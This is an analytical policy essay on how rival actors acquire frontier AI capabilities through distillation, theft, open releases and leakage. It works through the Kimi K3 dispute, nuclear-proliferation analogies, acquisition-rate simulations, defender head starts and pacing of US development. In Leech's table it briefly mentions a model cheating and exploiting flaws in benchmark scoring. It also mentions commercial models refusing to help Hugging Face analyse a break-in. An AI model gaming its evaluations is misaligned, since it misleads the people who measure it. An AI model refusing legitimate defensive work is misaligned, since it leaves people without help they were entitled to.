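The origins of Kimi K3 became a political question within a week of its announcement in July 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, and he threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. When American agencies made wider accusations in September, China's foreign ministry called them "groundless" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

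Users also found signs of Claude in K3's behaviour, and Zvi Mowshowitz collects several in *On Kimi K3* (2026). One user reported that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that its written reasoning tended to end with decisions about formatting, as Claude's does. Like Claude, K3 also gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the question was about investing in Anthropic.

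This is good evidence that Claude's outputs reached K3's training data, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. Beren points out that models' reasoning is now widespread on the internet, so a developer could collect some without running a campaign. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5, although Moonshot could have used newer material in the last stages of training.

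Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, guessed at the proportions. The guess covers only K3's "outsized benchmark gains", not everything the model can do.

| Suggested source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning to common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Underlying gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
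| Innovations that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |

Leech assigned only three of the 15 points for distillation to imitating outputs, and the other 12 to using frontier models to grade synthetic data or to choose the best of many answers. Lambert doubts that this kind of grading helps much, so the two disagree about the largest part of the estimate.

Distillation's share also depends on what counts as a gain. Excluding benchmark tuning and cheating leaves 55 points, and distillation makes up 27% of them. Excluding tuning to common uses as well raises its share of what remains to 43%.

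Leech gave no credit for techniques that only saved computing power. One person objected that such savings let a developer train a larger model, and Mowshowitz agrees. K3 is the largest open model so far, which Mowshowitz thinks explains many of its gains. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index is exactly on the trend for Chinese models, so there may be no unusual jump to explain. Distillation may still have contributed to the trend itself.

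The main evidence that K3 came from original research is its efficiency. Moonshot reports that changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. If algorithms in general improve between threefold and tenfold a year, that gain equals five to ten months of ordinary progress. Lambert concludes that covert distillation contributed at most a relatively small amount. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Fortune that limited compute had pushed Chinese laboratories to find ways for a model to relate the different parts of a text that use much less compute.

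Even these innovations have mixed origins. Lambert traces Kimi Delta Attention, one of K3's main components, to research that academics did much to develop. Distilled capabilities can be just as hard to trace, because once one Chinese developer has absorbed them, others can distil them from its model, as CNAS notes.

The dispute affects only how to classify Moonshot's own acquisition, which could count as development, distillation or some of each. Anyone who downloads K3 acquires it through a release.

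### From a share to a delay

Suppose Leech's 15% were exactly right and applied to all of K3's improvement over K2. It still wouldn't show how much later K3 would have appeared without distillation. If the work took ten months (illustrative), each of these delays would be consistent with the same 15%:

| What Moonshot would have done without distillation | Delay |
|---|---|
| Bought equivalent data from human experts | 1 month |
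| Made up the missing 15% at the pace of the other 85% | 1.8 months |
| Spent extra time creating the data it needed to start reinforcement learning | 6 months |

An analyst might instead count K3 as 0.85 of a development and 0.15 of a distillation. With constant rates, removing the distilled part would lengthen the average wait by about 18% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). This assumes that distillation's share of the gains equals its share of the rate, which is as untested as the delays in the table.

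Beren expects only a small delay because Chinese developers have alternatives. American laboratories pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Distillation is popular because it is cheaper and easier. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any example reasoning. This worked, although it was less efficient and somewhat erratic. A developer could also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the correct answers.

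CNAS argues that distillation brings faster and larger gains than a developer could make independently. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Fedasiuk argues that ending the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. None of the three estimates how many months that delay would last. Beren's examples are the most specific evidence. They make a very long delay unlikely, but they don't show how much the extra work would cost at K3's scale.

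The article *America First* uses Leech's estimate to suggest that slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That would be useful to know, but it would be another share rather than an estimate of delay. Estimating the delay requires asking what the developer would have done without those capabilities and how long that would have taken.

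Published lags can't be used to work out how much losing distillation would delay a follower either. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Published figures usually measure the first, while the second is a forecast. The delay from losing distillation is the difference between two forecasts of the second kind, one with distillation and one without.

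### What nuclear proliferation research offers

Researchers studying nuclear weapons have struggled with similar problems for decades. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, considered four ways for a terrorist group to get a bomb or the material for one, and gave these example values:

| Path | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Contribution |
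|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All paths | 100% | | 20% |

A successful group then has a 40% chance of making a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6% chance of ending in an attack. With two groups, each making 0.3 attempts a year, the chance of an attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn called these values one plausible set and noted that other informed estimates of the ten-year chance ranged from 1% to 50%.

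Both models add up paths, but Bunn's groups choose one path for each attempt, while Commey's actors can succeed by any path at any time. The effect of closing a path in Bunn's model therefore depends on what the groups do next. The ten-year chance would fall from 29% to 17% if attempts at insider theft stopped, but only to 24% if the groups spread those attempts across the other paths in the same proportions as before.

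Bunn expected groups to choose whichever path seemed most likely to work, and linked some paths directly. In one example, better security halves the success rate of both kinds of theft. This also reduces the supply of stolen material, so black-market success falls by 40%, and groups make 20% fewer attempts. Together, these changes lower the ten-year chance to 14%.

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) studied states instead. It divided the path to a nuclear weapon into three stages and used hazard models, which estimate how the rate of an event varies with an actor's circumstances. The US laboratory PNNL later tested its own model by "back-casting". It gave the model data from a past year, used it to predict how far each country had got towards a weapon, and compared the predictions with Singh and Way's classification. PNNL acknowledged that its models were not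 perfectly calibrated.

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) identified five serious problems with such studies. One was that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, yet researchers rarely checked whether other dates would change their findings. Another was that researchers overlooked factors such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and often used poor proxies.

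The problem with dates applies to AI. If the six successful actors in the earlier example each needed three more months to put their models to use, the total waiting time would rise from 10 to 11.5 actor-years, and the rates would fall to 0.35 for releases and 0.17 for development. Trying several definitions of acquisition in this way takes little effort. Back-casting should be easier for AI, because comparable models appear every few months.

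Bunn's observation about storage sites also applies to model weights. A site with material for a thousand bombs poses little more risk than one with material for ten, but each extra site adds another chance of weak security. Each extra data centre where a developer stores its weights adds to the risk in the same way.

The main difference from the nuclear case is that software can be copied. A seller of stolen uranium gives it up and has to find a buyer, a step Bunn considered a major barrier. Someone who publishes stolen weights can supply any number of strangers without meeting them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so there are also few successes to count. There are many more acquisitions of AI models, but hundreds of them may come from a single release.

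### Expert estimates and simulation

Where records are missing, analysts can ask experts to estimate a range for each route's rate. The question has to specify whether a theft still counts if another route has already succeeded, because that changes the probability. Experts can also estimate how many months longer an actor would take to succeed without a given route, which analysts can't learn from a record of which route succeeded first.

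A simulation then draws a value for each of the six rates, adds them, and repeats this thousands of times. Every value in the table is illustrative. Each rate has a 90% chance of lying within its range and is equally likely to be above or below its central value. The rates follow a lognormal distribution, so a rate is as likely to be less than half its central value as more than double it.

| Route | Central rate | Range | Chance of acquisition within a year across that range | Share of variance in the combined rate |
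|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign or competing releases | 0.35 | 0.12–1.05 | 51–81% | 24% |
| Independent development | 0.30 | 0.15–0.60 | 55–71% | 5% |
| Distillation | 0.15 | 0.05–0.45 | 57–71% | 4% |
| Theft | 0.08 | 0.008–0.80 | 58–81% | 62% |
| Intermediaries | 0.05 | 0.017–0.15 | 60–65% | 0.5% |
| Leakage | 0.02 | 0.002–0.20 | 61–68% | 4% |

The values in the fourth column come from changing one rate at a time and keeping the others at their central values. Those in the last column come from varying all six rates independently.

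Theft makes up only 8% of the central total but causes 62% of the variance in the combined rate, because its range is so wide. Occasional very high values also raise the average combined rate to 1.28 a year, compared with 0.95 when the central values are added up. Releases matter slightly more than theft for the chance of acquisition within a year, because once the theft rate is high, that chance is already close to 100% and raising the rate further adds little.

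These results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. If the experts were confident that the theft rate was within a factor of three of 0.08, instead of a factor of ten, its share of the variance would fall from 62% to 3%. Commey found a similar sensitivity when comparing release policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges, 18.3% with the main ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. These percentages are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities that the policy is best.

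Bunn decided against this kind of simulation because the shapes of the distributions were entirely unknown, and instead changed the inputs by plausible amounts. That is reasonable for a few inputs. With six routes, a simulation is still useful for deciding which rate to investigate first, if the analyst repeats it with different ranges. The simulation should also sample shared causes, such as the strictness of chip controls, before the rates that depend on them.

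Better evidence can narrow the ranges, but even if researchers knew an actor's exact combined rate, they couldn't predict when it would get a model, because the date would still depend on chance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

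## What the combined rate implies for withholding, security and pacing

A developer that keeps a model from spies and criminals usually keeps it from hospitals, software maintainers and small companies too. All of them may find substitutes, but not equally fast. Commey therefore compares the combined rates at which sophisticated adversaries (λS) and dispersed defenders (λD) acquire a substitute.

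### Whom withholding delays

Commey measures how long each group has the capability, but gives later years less weight. For a group with rate λ and a discount rate ρ,

discounted access = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

With Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today, and permanent access starting today is worth 1/0.35, or 2.86, discounted years. Discounted access increases with λ, so when a developer withholds a model, adversaries have more of it than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD.

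At the illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, withholding the model leaves adversaries with 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders with 1.90, a difference of 67 days. Releasing it would give both groups the full 2.86 years, so withholding removes 0.77 years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm adversaries would do in their 0.77 years and how much defenders would prevent in their 0.95.

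Withholding matters less to both groups when open-weight models are released quickly. If the contribution of foreign and competing releases to each group's rate rises from 0.35 to 2 a year, which is closer to what the measured lags imply, withholding delays adversaries by 0.34 years and defenders by 0.37. The difference between the two delays shrinks to 11 days.

### What release adds by a given date

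A government preparing for a particular date, such as an election, may care more about who will have the capability by then. If q is how useful the model is to a group, releasing it now adds

q × e^(−λt)

to that group's expected capability at time t. The second factor is the chance that the group would otherwise still have nothing.

At the illustrative rates, the chance of still lacking the model after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it then helps defenders more. Commey's baseline makes the model more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), so release helps adversaries more during the first seven months and defenders more after that.

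Release can easily add more to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Release then adds 0.68 to the adversaries after a year and 0.61 to the defenders. In another example, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, and release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

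Casual attackers gain the most from release, relative to what they had before. They can't steal a model or train one, so Commey sets their rate near zero. Release therefore gives them almost all of q.

### A threshold that may not exist

If adversaries will soon have an equivalent model, withholding this one prevents little of the harm they could do. Commey calculates how high λS must be before release does more good than controlled access, using a simplified model in which harm rises in proportion to capability.

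Let H be the discounted harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability permanently from today. Let B be the net value of everything else that release changes: the gains to defenders and other users, minus casual misuse and irreversible losses. Controlled access prevents adversaries' harm only until they find a substitute, which saves a share ρ/(λS + ρ) of H. At a rate of 0.95, that share is 27%. Release is better when B is larger than the harm that control would prevent. Rearranging Commey's condition gives the threshold

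λS* = ρ(H/B − 1)

The table uses an illustrative H of 10 and a discount rate of 0.35.

| Net value of everything else (B) | Threshold | Better policy when λS is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | Release, whatever λS is |
| 4 | 0.53 a year | Release |
| 2 | 1.4 a year | Controlled access |
| −1 | None | Controlled access, whatever λS is |

In the top row, release does so much good that it would be worthwhile even if adversaries had no other route to the model. In the bottom row, casual misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits, so release would be a mistake even if every intelligence service already had an equivalent. An adversary's ability to acquire the model quickly therefore strengthens the case for release but isn't enough to justify it.

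A developer's decision to restrict or openly release a model is weak evidence of which row applies. Commey points out that controlled access earns subscription revenue whether or not it delays anyone, and that open release can increase a company's market share while misuse harms other people.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. This protects them only if they put defences in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, then

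chance of success = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

This is the limited-period formula for competing routes, with deployment replacing one of the routes. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, or an average wait of 4.8 months. All the rates in the table are illustrative.

| | Three-month head start | One-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95) | 42% | 70% |
| Defenders deploy twice as fast | 65% | 84% |
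| Adversaries are half as fast | 44% | 80% |
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λS = 4) | 8% | 11% |

With a three-month head start, deployment speed matters far more than the adversaries' rate. Even if no adversary could succeed in that time, the head start would have only a 46% chance of success, because most defenders would not have finished. A developer planning a short head start might do better to spend on patching than on more security. In the bottom row, a longer head start hardly helps, since even an unlimited one would succeed only 11% of the time.

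Deployment usually takes several steps, which makes a short head start even less useful. If defenders first had to write a patch and then install it, and each step took 2.4 months on average, the three-month chance would fall from 42% to 31%. The one-year chance would barely change.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model those steps in more detail. A laboratory chooses how many weeks to give defenders a new model before attackers get it. Defenders then have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while attackers have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that defenders have shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. Adding up the average times for each step, and ignoring attacks that start from a patch, gives these waits:

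| | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have a working exploit | 11.7 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders have shipped a patch | 13.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides at once saves attackers 4.6 weeks and defenders only 3.0. If only defenders have it, they release the patch about a week and a half before attackers using the older AI model have an exploit. Users still have to install the patch, which is modeled as taking up to nine more weeks.

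Landolt and colleagues found that a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of random draws for each of four model upgrades. For the upgrade to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best length was 24 weeks, and the frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.27. The best length is much less certain than the choice of policy, because it was typically 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two and also depends on an assumed cost of delay. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimated the success probabilities from benchmark results.

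The game also leaves out the routes that determine λS, since its attackers can't steal, distil or download an equivalent model during the head start. At Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, they would have a 35% chance of getting one within 168 days. But the first open-weight model comparable at attacking simulated networks arrived about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so this head start would probably have ended before attackers could download an equivalent.

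### What happened under Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders such a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American members of the project with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models.

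Compared with the excluded firms, members more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra discoveries didn't overwhelm the people who write patches.

The benefits also seem to have reached firms without access. Independent researchers earn bounties for finding flaws in companies' software, and members were now finding many of those flaws first. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

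Evidence about attacks is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of members' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and disclosures more than doubled, which would by itself cut the share by more than half. The result is good evidence that publishing so many flaws did not help attackers much, but it doesn't show that attackers succeeded less often.

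Mosk also lists several limits. Anthropic chose the members, the Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and the data shows when a vendor issued a fix but not when customers installed it. Because μ depends partly on installation, the study can't give a value for μ. The comparison still suggests that large vendors can turn early access into patches within a few months, faster than the slow case in Commey's examples.

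### How much the ranking depends on the assumptions

Commey's full simulation compares four policies: controlled access, a head start followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. In this version, harm rises faster than the capability gap between adversaries and defenders. Welfare scores are in arbitrary units, and less negative scores are better.

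| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Head start, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best head start at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it is not a recommended length. How often each option is best also depends on the chosen ranges. With the widest ranges, controlled access is best almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

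Casual misuse matters even more than the adversaries' rate. The next table shows how often controlled access is best when each input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misuse after release | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of release to users | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off losses from controlled access, such as a breach or service failure | 25.8% | 12.7% |
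| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

People who favour withholding a model can therefore accept that intelligence services will soon have an equivalent and still object to release because of who else would get it. Safeguards on open weights only partly answer this objection, because skilled users can remove them, though Commey's baseline assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse.

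Nobody can take back published weights. Commey assigns safeguarded release a one-off penalty of 0.38 for this, but with a penalty of about 0.73, safeguarded release would rank below controlled access at the baseline. The 1.72-year head start would still rank above controlled access with that penalty, because the irreversible step comes later and so counts for less. A reader who thinks that a leaked or misused model could cause a catastrophe should probably use a penalty much higher than 0.73.

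Since λS and λD are only illustrative, even the claim that adversaries are faster is an assumption. It seems reasonable for a state that can steal weights, but much less obvious for a small criminal group compared with a well-funded hospital chain, when both may be waiting for the same open-weight release.

### If the leading developers slow down

Unlike withholding a model that already exists, *pacing* means slowing the development of the next one. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use the word for moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Their main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly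 estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

Theft, leakage, distillation and access through intermediaries all require the leader's model to exist. In the illustrative table of six routes, these four contribute 0.30 of the total rate of 0.95 a year. If the leader never built the model, the actor's rate of acquiring something as good would fall to 0.65, and its average wait would rise from 1.05 years to 1.54. The rate might fall further, because some foreign releases also depend on distilling American models. Lifland and colleagues likewise argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

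Pacing would therefore slow the followers too, but probably by less than it slows the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap between the United States and China would be if American developers slowed down. They distinguish homegrown capability, which comes from China's own chips, engineers and data, from US-derived capability, which comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning engineers, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research.

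A simple model shows how much depends on that division. Suppose that Chinese developers are seven months behind and currently progress as fast as American ones. A share h of their speed is homegrown. The rest comes from American models and is proportional to the gap in capability, because a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. If American developers slow to a fraction v of their present speed, and v is greater than h, the lag eventually settles at

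lag = 7 × (v − h)/(v(1 − h)) months

All the shares and speeds below are illustrative.

| Homegrown share of Chinese speed | Lag if US developers slow to 80% | Lag if they slow to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 25% | 6.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 75% | 1.8 months | Chinese developers overtake after about 27 months |

If Chinese progress depended entirely on American models, the lag would stay at seven months however much American developers slowed down. If three quarters of that progress came from domestic work, even a modest slowdown would remove most of the American lead. Today's lag is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row is right.

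tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips as US-derived, but the chips would keep working if American developers slowed down. So they belong in the model's homegrown share unless export controls also stop the smuggling.

Estimates of the homegrown share are indirect. Parrack (2026) guesses in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which would put the Chinese laboratory's own speed at about 53% of the American one's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing advances to keep the gap at one or two years instead of four or five. Those gaps are much longer than the measured lags, but they also imply that much of China's progress comes from American inputs.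 Kimi K3's efficiency gains are evidence for a larger homegrown share.

Several writers think rivals would catch up anyway. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) uses game theory to argue that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, and reviews ways for each country to verify the other's slowdown. Bauschard criticises the idea of an AI race in *The Race to What?* (2026), but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. A joint slowdown would be hard to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

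Parrack replies that America's main advantage is its roughly nine-to-one lead in compute, which matters more than a lead of a few months. An American laboratory that slowed down could match its Chinese rival's speed with under a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety, security and customers. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, also treats total compute as a more important advantage than the gap between the best models. This is a good argument against the fear that a smaller lead would leave the United States helpless, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need only one copy of a sufficiently capable model.

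### Security, access checks and chip controls

Better security and access checks would make pacing easier. If half of Chinese progress is homegrown, and these measures halve the rate at which Chinese developers gain from a given gap, American developers could slow to 67% of their current speed and still keep a seven-month lead. Parrack adds that pacing would give American laboratories time to improve their security, and that without better security other states could take much of the lead overnight.

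When a developer withholds a model, security also has the advantage of delaying adversaries without delaying defenders. The table compares measures at Commey's illustrative rates. It assumes that half of the defenders' rate comes from foreign and competing releases and none from theft, distillation or intermediaries.

| What ends | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | Adversaries' lead in discounted access |
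|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.70 | 67 days |
| Theft | 0.87 | 0.70 | 48 days |
| Distillation and resold access | 0.75 | 0.70 | 16 days |
| Theft, distillation and resold access | 0.67 | 0.70 | Defenders lead by 10 days |
| Foreign and competing releases | 0.60 | 0.35 | 137 days |

Ending foreign releases slows adversaries more than any other measure in the table, but it slows defenders even more and doubles the adversaries' lead. Security and access checks look better when the comparison counts the defenders' delay as well as the adversaries'. They are also worth more together than separately, although adversaries will shift some effort to the routes that remain open.

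Access checks can also block defenders, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a break-in. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep an approved model on their own machines, or that developers could offer identified emergency responders a less restricted service, with detailed logs and a review afterwards.

tilmanr and Schaeffer would give distillation particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is relatively fixable. The illustrative rates point the same way, with distillation contributing almost twice as much as theft. But theft deserves more weight when a developer keeps a model entirely internal, which already rules out distillation and resale.

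Chip controls, by contrast, slow homegrown development, which continues even if the leading developers pause, so the controls matter most for pacing. In the model above, the homegrown share sets the lowest speed at which American developers can keep any lead. Controls may already be having some effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That is only two months more than their average lag since 2023, but much more than the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed on a general index in November.
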